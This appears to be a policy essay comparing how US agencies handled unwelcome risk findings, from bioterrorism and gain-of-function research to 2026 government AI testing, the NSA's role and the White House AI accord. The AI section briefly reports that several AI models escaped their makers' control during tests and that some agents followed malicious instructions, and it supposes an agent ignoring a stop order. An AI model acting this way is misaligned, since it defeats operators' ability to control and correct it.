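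The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the department's assessment for mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted its results, and for models far more detailed than the data could support. The Council's committee also wanted the probability that an attacker chooses a course of action to be "an output of analysis, not an input".

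Before the report was public, DHS received a draft to check for secrets and used it to write a technical rebuttal. The attachments, DHS (2008), run to more than 280 pages and include a section on "alleged" mathematical errors. They also contain a May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academy of Sciences from Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a research centre that DHS funded, and Barry Ezell, an Army analyst. The letter reported on a DHS poll of seven experts about using event trees and probabilities to study terrorism. Five agreed that these were useful tools. Two had reservations about relying on them alone but wanted to add other methods rather than drop them.

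This was a reasonable defence of event trees but a weak one of DHS's model because, as the letter acknowledged, the experts did not necessarily know the model and had answered only in general terms. The two doubters shared the Council's objection to relying exclusively on experts' guesses about attackers.

The two sides partly agreed. Ezell and von Winterfeldt accepted that analysts must estimate the probabilities afresh whenever the government adds a defence. Their example was equipment to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, which might deter terrorists from trying. The two sides still disagreed about whether experts should revise the probabilities by hand or a model should calculate them from the attacker's aims. Revising them by hand is slow when there are 28 agents and many possible defences to compare. Calculated probabilities can be wrong because the analyst must assume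 what the attacker wants and knows, and real groups often choose badly. DHS was right that the newer methods were still unproven.

The dispute seems to have come more from an organisational frame than from an agency protecting its budget. DHS had asked for the review, and neither method would have made bioterrorism look unimportant. The department's contractors came from a field in which the hazard doesn't adapt to the safeguards, and they kept that field's assumptions.

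DHS's control over publication deserves some suspicion. In Fox News' *Terrorism risk review outdated before release*, the committee's chair, Greg Parnell, said the review took two years, including six months for DHS to examine it. DHS updated the assessment every two years, so by September 2008 the review was criticising a version that was going out of date. A security check is legitimate for a report on biological weapons, and the timetable alone doesn't show how much of the six months the check needed. But DHS had less reason to hurry if it was also using that time to prepare its case against the report. When the report was published, DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable", which left DHS to decide which ones qualified.

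### Who judges research that makes germs more dangerous

Health agencies can have the same conflict of interest. The US National Institutes of Health funds some experiments that may make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope these experiments will help them recognise a dangerous natural strain before it starts a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one.

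In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza viruses and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. Estimates of the risk differed even more than they had in Kansas. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 percent for each year that a laboratory did the riskiest influenza work. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did that kind of work, calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years.

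NIH, the main funder of the research, hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to compare its risks and benefits. An advisory board that NIH administered then used the study to write recommendations. The study, completed in 2016, was still more careful than DHS's in one important respect. Gryphon considered the evidence on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would infect someone, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. The advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra scrutiny, but that existing rules did not adequately cover all of that part.

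*Supporting Information* (2024), a supplement on the event trees in a Gryphon accident model, cites DHS's 2012 assessment and shows how much a small technical choice can matter. Modellers often spread an unknown quantity evenly over a logarithmic scale, which has no zero, so they replace zero with a small positive number. If the highest value is 100 million, replacing zero with 1 gives a middle value of 10,000, while replacing it with one hundred-millionth gives a middle value of 1. Gryphon's modellers chose 1, which is more cautious when the quantity is an amount of virus, and reported that the choice hardly affected the chance of infection. The Council had criticised DHS for doing too little of this kind of checking.

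After the pause ended in December 2017, a committee in the health department, NIH's parent agency, reviewed the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. NIH decided which proposals to send, and the committee saw only a few. Few experiments may have met the definition, so the small number does not prove that NIH held any back, but outsiders could not easily check because the committee met in private. NIH does better on the other tests. It paid for a serious study of the risk, published it and kept to the pause for three years.

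In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and a pause on it elsewhere until the government had a new policy. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the policy, in consultation with the national security adviser and the health department. This would have moved part of the decision away from NIH, the main funder, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a policy. Meanwhile, NIH asked scientists to report which of their own grants fell under the order, so people who stood to lose funding made the initial assessment.

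## Government assessment of AI risk and the pressures on it in 2026

In biodefence, DHS and NIH judged programmes they ran or paid for. The most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, are by contrast built by private companies, and governments mostly test what those companies let them see. Some of the testers work for science or trade ministries and others for security agencies.

Findings about AI risk can affect a security agency in two opposite ways. Some concern what AI could do for an enemy. A tester might count how often a model breaks into a simulated company network, or check how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. An alarming result gives the agency more to defend against, and usually a reason to ask for more money. Other findings concern whether a government's own AI does what its operators want. A targeting system might mistake a bus for a missile launcher,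 or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) might ignore an order to stop. A bad result gives the agency reason to delay or redesign something it is already buying. If organisational interest explains resistance, we would expect agencies to welcome the first kind of finding and resist the second.

### Who does the assessing

| Body | Parent | Size | Legal basis | Access to AI | Publication |
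|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (US) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | No law defines its duties | Voluntary agreements with companies | Stopped in June 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About $80–90 million a year | No law defines its duties | Voluntary agreements with companies | Regular |
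| Operational test office (US) | Defense Department | About 46 staff, down from 94 | Act of Congress, 1983 | Approves test plans for major weapons | Annual report to Congress |
| National Security Agency (US) | Defense Department | Classified | Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to partners | Classified, with some sharing |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | White House | Cabinet-level members | Presidential decision | Voluntary | First report due about February 2027 |

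The American centre's budget comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for this year, because it includes part of a loan, and gives the British almost six times as much money and over three times the staff. (Transformer is an AI news site whose main funder also supports AI safety research.)

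Of these five bodies, only the Pentagon's test office has duties that Congress wrote into law. The others depend on ministers or the president for their duties and on companies for most of what they test.

### The American centre

The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. Early in 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss some of the institute's staff. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported this a week after Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff were not invited to the summit.

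In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him saying that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", which gave it a dual mandate. It has since changed its name again, because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". A new name proves little by itself, since Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 and continued to publish.

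In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, the AI company where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since run the centre as well. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics soften the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

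In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Officials were also increasingly worried that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

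That concern was reasonable, since a detailed account of how to get dangerous help from a model could itself be dangerous, but the centre could withhold its methods and still publish its conclusions. In September 2025 it had reported that AI agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. Lutnick's department publicised this finding about reliability, but it concerned a competitor's models.

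The centre has continued to test models privately. In July its parent institute launched a separate programme that grades AI systems in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Performance grades can be useful, but the public can't learn from them what the centre has found about dangerous uses.

### The National Security Agency's new role

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gives several departments 60 days to set up a secret test of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before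 releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order rules out any compulsory licence and gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) only a consulting role.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The objection is sound, although the arrangement differs from the Atomic Energy Commission's control over fallout research because the NSA doesn't build these models and has no obvious reason to call a dangerous one safe. But the NSA does use them, and an agency that relies on a model has some interest in keeping it available.

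The order's scope fits the prediction about organisational interest. It creates a process and a deadline for assessing what AI could do to computer systems, but no process for checking whether the government's own AI obeys its operators. An innocent explanation is that the threat to computers was urgent. That June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence.

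In June, officials took that threat seriously enough to place export controls on two models from an American company, Anthropic, citing national security. Anthropic switched off both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). Amazon had taken concerns about safety at Anthropic to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Commerce Department's testers had apparently examined the model days earlier, but Transformer concludes that their work had little influence on the decision.

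In this episode, officials stopped two commercial AI models based on evidence that the public could not see. Whatever else was wrong with the episode, they did not play down the risk. Business interests then opposed the halt, and both models later returned to the market.

The rules for testing models have stayed secret too. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Members of Congress complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over the main ones, according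 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Developers who know the exact questions can train a model to pass without making it safer, and a published list of dangerous skills might help attackers. Neither is a reason to keep the starting date secret.

### The Pentagon's test office

Findings about a government's own AI would come largely from the people who test its weapons. In 1983 Congress created an operational test office inside the Pentagon because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. A major weapon cannot enter full production until the office's director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing weapons that use AI.

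In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the office from 94 people to about 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that much of its work duplicated what others did and that the change would save more than 300 million dollars a year. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that the cut was partly a response to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. If so, the motive was to protect a favoured programme. But Golden Dome was not mainly an AI programme, so the cut is poor evidence that anyone wanted to avoid a finding about AI.

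It still makes such findings less likely. Suppose an autonomous drone attacks the wrong target with probability p each time it flies. The chance that n independent test flights reveal no error at all is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1-p)^n$$

If the chance of an error is one in a thousand on each flight, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 flights will pass without one. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 flights without an error, and they have to repeat at least some of them when an update changes how the software behaves. Flights over empty desert also provide little evidence of how the software would behave over a crowded town.

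Halving the test office leaves fewer people whose job is to tell a programme manager that 300 flights were not enough. It doesn't halve the number of flights, because the armed services run most of them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also works on testing methods, but its main task is to get the armed forces to use AI.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

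In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It objected to the surveillance on civil liberties grounds and to the weapons partly on technical grounds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in February that frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

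Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans for either use, that the law and their own policies already covered the matter, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. When Anthropic refused to give in, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies whose products an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures against the company, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law.

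Most of this was an argument about who decides how a country fights, and the Pentagon's position is respectable because elected governments, not software companies, are responsible for that. But Amodei had also made a claim about reliability that, if correct, would give the Pentagon reason to limit a use of AI it wanted to keep open. Officials could have answered by publishing test results or accepting the joint research. If Amodei's account of the offer is accurate, refusing it counts against the Pentagon on the fourth test, failure to study the uncertainty.

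The evidence is weaker here than in the fallout case. Amodei's warning was a supplier's judgment, not a published study like Knapp's, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing contract terms, not for a finding. Still, officials who only wanted different terms could have bought from a competitor. The designation went well beyond that, and other companies will have noticed what happened to Anthropic after it called its own product unfit for a military use.

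The dispute also hurt a security agency. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June. An agency protecting its own mission would not normally give up a tool it was using, so the loss is more consistent with pressure from political leaders than with organisational interest.

### The September accord and the task force

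Over the summer, several AI models got out of their makers' control during tests. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised four layers of protection: controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary but "morally binding". Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing".

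On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord "nonbinding". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

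The accord is evidence that the government doesn't always resist warnings about AI, because reports that AI was hard to control led the president to request action. But it covers the companies' conduct, not the government's own use of their products. Its audit arrangement is also weak, because a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can end the audits without breaking any law. Assessors can be honest about whoever pays them, as when DHS paid for reviews of its Kansas laboratory and the reviewers rejected its work twice. But Congress had required those reviews, and the public could read them.

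The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is in charge of the accord. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it together. Vance and Bessent are also members. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that it is also supposed to prevent "overregulation".

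Those instructions give the task force a dual mandate, and the administration is open about caring more about winning the AI race. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it tells visitors that America is in a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." An intelligence chief is also likely to see AI mainly in terms of foreign threats, because that is what intelligence officers study. The consumer agency might balance this, and the task force is to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. It has not yet produced a report, so nobody can say how it treats unwelcome evidence. Trump has also asked his science advisers for a separate report on AI's risks.

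### What companies let assessors publish

Voluntary access gives companies some of the power that agencies held in the earlier cases. Under the June White House order, the government's access to a covered model comes with nondisclosure requirements and limits on how officials may use it. Such terms can protect real trade secrets, but they can also keep outsiders from checking the evidence behind a conclusion.

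The American centre has had access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, and that the government had renegotiated the older agreements to fit its priorities. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. The company that supplies the model and the government that funds the assessor can both object to publication in such an arrangement.

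### The British institute

The British AI Security Institute also has no legal power to require developers to provide a model, and it has close ties to the security services. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, became the institute's interim director. The institute has not stopped speaking publicly, which suggests that close ties to intelligence agencies are not enough to silence an assessor.

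Transformer, by contrast, reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The difference in their budgets may explain some of this. The British institute also contributes to regulation and works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. It appears to have more influence across its government than the American centre has.

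A government institute with close ties to intelligence agencies found faults in leading companies' products, and the public learned of them because the companies published the documents describing them. These documents are therefore better evidence of what the institute can find than of what it could publish against a company's wishes.

The British example is also limited because it concerns weaknesses in American companies' commercial models, and a security agency can use such findings. A harder test would be a British report that an AI system already used by the British armed forces was unreliable. The institute's record makes such a report more plausible but does not establish that one would appear.

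### How the evidence fits the four tests

The clearest evidence of resistance in 2026 is that American officials stopped the centre from publishing reports, withheld the testing framework and refused to release documents after agreeing to settle a lawsuit over them. But the order to stop publishing covered reassuring reports as well as alarming ones, so it is as consistent with a general preference for secrecy as with a wish to hide bad news.

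There is some evidence that the government is failing to study the uncertainty. The test office has lost half its staff just as the armed forces are buying more AI, and the centre's budget is tiny compared with the industry it examines. Yet the government has started new tests, requested two reports and set dates for outside audits. It is studying some of the risk, and puts most of its effort into what enemies might do.

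Evidence for the other two tests is mostly missing. No internal paper has become public that shows officials privately think AI is more dangerous, or the Pentagon's own systems less reliable, than they tell the public. There is also no pair of comparable studies, one about an enemy's AI and one about the government's, in which officials plainly demanded more proof for the unwelcome result. The DeepSeek report comes closest, since the centre sharply criticised a Chinese product, but there is no sign that officials suppressed an equally sharp report about a system the government uses.

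This absence offers little reassurance, because the papers that exposed the Atomic Energy Commission's conduct over the sheep came out more than twenty years after the first trial. But it means that, for now, any charge that findings about military AI were deliberately suppressed would be a guess.

Pressure from senior officials is the best supported of the rival explanations. The White House removed a director, and administration officials stopped reports from a civilian centre that had no weapons programme to defend. Rivalry between offices probably also contributed. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the June order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

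### When secrecy may be justified

Control over publication is harder to judge when the finding could be used as a weapon. Suppose an AI company's model discovered a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and the NSA asked the company to stop the research and withhold the result.

An agency that made such a request would not be dismissing the finding. A flaw in a widely used code also differs from a forecast of fallout or cooling because anyone who reads about the flaw may be able to exploit it. Delay can protect people if engineers use the time to replace the code.

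How much it protects them depends on how soon somebody else finds the same flaw. If the chance of that is q each month and the repair takes T months, the chance that an outsider gets there first is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^T$$

If q is 5 percent per month, a repair that takes one year has a 46 percent chance of coming too late. The chance rises to 71 percent if the repair takes two years, and to 91 percent if secrecy slows it to four. These numbers are illustrative, but AI probably raises q because rival laboratories can use their own models to work on the same problem.

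The NSA would also have a conflict of interest. It breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so a secret weakness can help its codebreaking while endangering the communications it protects. Its history gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen a national encryption standard against an attack that it kept secret and that academics did not rediscover until about 1990. It also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by brute force. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested that the agency had deliberately weakened it.

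An NSA request for secrecy would look more like caution than resistance if the agency told the maintainers of the affected software about the weakness and agreed on a publication date. If it wanted to keep the weakness for its own code-breakers to use, it would have reason to do neither, and outsiders might not notice the difference for months.

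## Which features of an organisation go with resistance

If the National Security Agency asked a company to keep quiet about a broken code, outsiders would have to guess its reasons. In older cases the files are at least partly open, so we can compare the agencies that resisted a finding with those that did not. The last four rows of the table give the results of the four tests, which are judgments. Someone who weighed the evidence differently could reasonably change a few of them.

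| | Fallout | Fire damage | Nuclear winter | Climate change | Kansas laboratory | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Atomic Energy Commission, 1953–65 | Nuclear targeting staff, 1960 to early 1990s | Pentagon, 1983–86 | CIA and Pentagon, 1974–2025 | Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 2010–12 | US government, 2026 |
| Finding | Bomb tests may have harmed children and sheep | Fire would add greatly to blast damage | Smoke could ruin harvests worldwide | A changing climate could bring hunger and conflict | Nearly 70% chance of an outbreak in 50 years | AI can attack networks and may disobey its operators |
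| Threat to mission | High | Low for the weapons, higher for the staff's methods | High | Low, except for limits on military emissions | High for this one project | Low for enemies' AI, higher for the government's own |
| Control of data and publication | Mostly the Commission | The targeting staff | Shared, but targets were secret | Mostly civilian scientists | DHS held the data, reviewers published | Companies and government |
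| Fear of lawsuits | Strong | None | None | Little | Not documented | Not documented |
| Secrecy | Moderate | Very high | High for war plans only | Low | Low | High |
| Rival experts | Few | Some, with no power over the plan | Many | Many | Two expert reviews | Some, mostly with voluntary access |
| Would an error show? | Slowly, if at all | Only in a nuclear war | Only in a nuclear war | Over decades | Within days or weeks | Quickly for a break-in, perhaps not for a weapon |
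| Outcome | Tests continued, one study stayed unpublished until 1979 | Research cancelled | Science largely accepted, policy unchanged | Agencies accepted it, politicians later cut it back | Reviewers rejected both assessments, DHS went ahead | Test reports stopped, audits promised |
| Stricter standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Private views differ | Yes | No sign | Little sign | No sign | No sign | No evidence yet |
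| Control used against finding | Yes | Yes | Mildly | By politicians | No sign | Yes, but against all results |
| Uncertainty left unstudied | Yes | Yes, until 1980 | Partly | By politicians, in 2025 | Yes | Partly |

### Judging one's own programme

An official with a dual mandate has to judge warnings that, if accepted, would delay the official's own work. The Atomic Energy Commission fits this pattern, as does DHS, which wanted the Kansas laboratory and also assessed its risk. The Energy Department fits it least well, because around 1980 it promoted coal and paid for research on carbon dioxide but obstructed very little. The targeting staff had no dual mandate, since it was not responsible for safety, yet it left fire out of its damage estimates for three decades.

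An agency that controls publication can resist a finding more easily, because it can delay a study without refuting it. Weiss's leukaemia count stayed unpublished for 14 years after the Commission objected to it. Control over publication overlaps with one of the four tests, so the two will tend to appear together whatever the cause. But an agency can hold this power without using it, as when DHS saw the first Kansas review before the public did and the criticism still came out intact. The National Cancer Institute, by contrast, delayed its thyroid results even though it had no weapons programme to protect.

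If nobody else has data, critics can only argue about the agency's own numbers. Knapp, for example, had to work from the Commission's ground readings. Rival experts don't help much if the agency can ignore them. In the fire case, RAND predicted a firestorm in 1952 and the head of the Navy complained in 1960, but neither could change the war plan.

### Lawsuits and secrecy

A lawsuit can turn a scientific paper into evidence. An agency's lawyers may then want to withhold a result that its scientists accept, or prefer that nobody investigates further. The fullest record of this comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate government experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. The committee found thousands of experiments, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). Most used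 radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm.

Officials worried most about experiments in which hospital patients were injected with plutonium that nobody expected to help them. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the wartime bomb project, recommended releasing a report on two of the injections. The new Atomic Energy Commission overruled him. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* quotes a declassification officer who feared a "devastating lawsuit" and thought the report's cold tone would have a very poor effect on the public. The following summer, the heads of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory thought releasing the report would not harm the national interest, but the Commission still refused. A fuller report written in 1950 became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

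The Commission also made this a general rule in a 1947 memorandum, apparently the one Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote on 17 April. The memorandum, whose wording Deseret News printed, told staff to mark papers on human experiments secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". ACHRE found that staff at first applied the rule even to routine checks on plant workers. Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, protested that his chapter contained no human experimentation, unless measuring a man's height counted. Until at least April 1949, insurance and public relations officials reviewed medical papers before release. The insurance branch remarked that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

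The Commission said publicly that secrecy should cover only national security, so it fails the test that compares private and public views. Its officials may not have seen a contradiction. ACHRE could not rule out that some thought public alarm would endanger the country by weakening support for the weapons programme.

Classification explains less about the fallout case than these papers suggest. From 1951, presidential orders allowed officials to classify information only for national security, and by 1955 less than 5 percent of the Commission's medical programme was classified. The disputes over Knapp's and Weiss's papers came years later, and Weiss worked from death certificates. When officials could no longer classify information, they had other ways to keep it from the public. In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general sent out conclusions about radiation exposure with a note that they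 were not classified but "should not be given general publicity". Researchers who collected milk and urine downwind of the bomb tests said they were doing "nutritional studies".

Fear of lawsuits also fits some cases poorly. The Public Health Service went ahead with its thyroid survey in 1965 even though the White House had asked about the government's liability. Nobody could sue the targeting staff over a fire in Moscow, yet the staff resisted for longer than the Commission did.

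Legal caution can even work against an agency's own mission. The Air Force had good reason to want its contractors to learn why rockets failed. But a member of the board that investigated one failed Air Force launch recalls in The Space Review that every extra copy of an accident report raised the chance that a court would order its release.

### What the staff know and what they could lose

Staff tend to leave out an effect that none of them knows how to calculate. The fire case is the best example. DHS's bioterrorism model also fits, because its developers came from a field where hazards come from equipment such as pumps and valves. The Commission fits worst, because it had the right expert, Knapp, in its own Fallout Studies Branch. His colleagues in another division attacked his work.

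Agencies also resist findings that imply closure more than findings that imply repair, because closure takes work away from their staff while repairs add to it. The Pentagon welcomed fuel savings in Iraq but did not want limits on its emissions. DHS improved the design of the Kansas laboratory and went on defending the site. The fire case is again the exception. Brode had made the repair easy by turning fire damage into a number that planners could add to their existing tables, but Admiral Colley still cancelled the research.

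The Commission's conduct in 1965 doesn't fit well either. A treaty had ended open-air tests two years earlier, so Weiss's count could no longer stop them. It could still have led to lawsuits or turned people against the underground tests, which sometimes leaked.

The visibility of errors may matter as much as any of these features. *Failing to Learn?* (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failures than from successes. Nuclear war planners have no comparable failures to observe, because no one has ever tried out a nuclear war plan. But visible failures don't guarantee that an organisation will learn. GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* found that project managers did not routinely collect or share lessons from past accidents. According to *Organizational Learning at NASA*, investigators of the shuttle *Columbia*'s break-up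 in 2003 found "chilling similarities" to the loss of *Challenger* 17 years earlier.

No single feature perfectly separates the cases of resistance from the other cases. Nuclear winter threatened the Pentagon at least as much as fallout threatened the Commission, but the Pentagon behaved better, accepting the basic science and paying for more research. This was most likely because it couldn't have ended the argument, since many of the scientists worked for universities or civilian agencies and Congress was asking questions. The comparison suggests that the size of the threat influences whether an agency fights a finding, but that the agency's success depends more on whether outsiders can collect data and publish.

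### The five explanations against the cases

Organisational interest explains the broad pattern best. The Pentagon accepted warnings about the climate but kept its own emissions out of the limits, and in 2026 officials put much more effort into studying enemies' use of AI than into checking the government's own. Organisational interest is a poor explanation for the failure to count fire damage, since counting it would have made the weapons look more effective. It also predicts stronger resistance to the nuclear winter findings than the Pentagon showed.

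Inherited expertise and routine explain the case of fire better. They also explain why almost everyone overlooked the smoke before 1982, including scientists with nothing to protect. But they cannot explain Dunning's memorandum of 1965, because Dunning understood the subject and was thinking about the consequences. The memorandum advised against trying to stop another agency's study because the attempt might harm the Commission.

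If secrecy itself causes resistance, errors should last longest where the fewest people can see the work. Most of the fallout record does not fit this prediction. The fire case does, because for many years officials above the targeting staff did not know that the staff's manual existed. The order that stopped American AI testers from publishing also fits, because it covered favourable findings as well as unfavourable ones.

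Pressure from political leaders best explains the climate cases of 2019 and 2025 and much of what happened to AI testing in 2026, because the position changed while the staff and the data stayed the same. The clearest counterexample is the planners' omission of fire, which continued after President Eisenhower's science adviser told him about it in 1960.

An agency whose scepticism is justified should pass all four tests. In the table, only the climate agencies come close, and they were mostly accepting bad news. The sceptics were still right about particular flaws in nearly every case. Weiss's cluster could have been chance, Knapp's range was wide, and Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter had little support. But an agency that is right about a weakness in a study still resists the finding if it declines to do the work that would settle the matter. In these cases, that was more common than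 pure obstruction or pure scientific caution.

### Agencies that exaggerate danger

A large literature accuses security agencies of exaggerating threats, which is almost the opposite of resistance. The Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* reports that the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested observer would think justified. Both threat inflation and resistance are judged by comparing how officials treat a danger with the evidence for it. Cramer's *National security panics* describes three American exaggerations of outside threats, mainly the Soviet one, which peaked in 1950, 1960 and 1980. In much the same decades, officials played down the harm their own bombs could do to Utah, to cities and to the climate.

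In the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, the defence analyst Benjamin Friedman attributes the exaggeration of threats to how the costs and benefits of defence programmes are distributed. All taxpayers share the cost of a large programme, so each has little reason to study the threat used to justify it. The benefits go to a few services, contractors and districts, which have every reason to exaggerate the threat and also hold most of the information about it. Cato is a libertarian think tank that wants a more restrained foreign policy, and Friedman's argument supports that position.

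The same reasoning can predict neglect. Friedman writes that a threat may get little response if dealing with it would greatly harm a few people and slightly benefit many. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 percent chance per decade of starting an outbreak that would cost 10 billion dollars. That is an expected loss of 100 million dollars, or about 30 cents for each American. The laboratory's 400 employees could lose their jobs if it closed, so they are much more likely to write to Congress than people who each face an expected loss of 30 cents.

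Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, adds that officials face worse consequences for spending too little on a threat than for spending too much. An organisation set up to deal with one threat, such as the National Counter-Terrorism Center, also needs people to keep taking that threat seriously. Rosenberg separates deliberate exaggeration from sincere alarm, but admits that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intent. Documents sometimes help, such as the Iraq War memo in which the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his staff to "keep elevating the threat".

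One rule might explain both kinds of error: agencies favour risks that enlarge their task and play down risks that would shrink it. The CIA's readiness to believe in global cooling fits this rule, as does Weinberger's claim that nuclear winter made new weapons more urgent. The most telling example is from 2010, because it shows one agency treating two risks from the same disease differently. DHS assumed, without calculating either probability, that foot-and-mouth disease was far more likely to arrive from elsewhere than to escape from its own laboratory.

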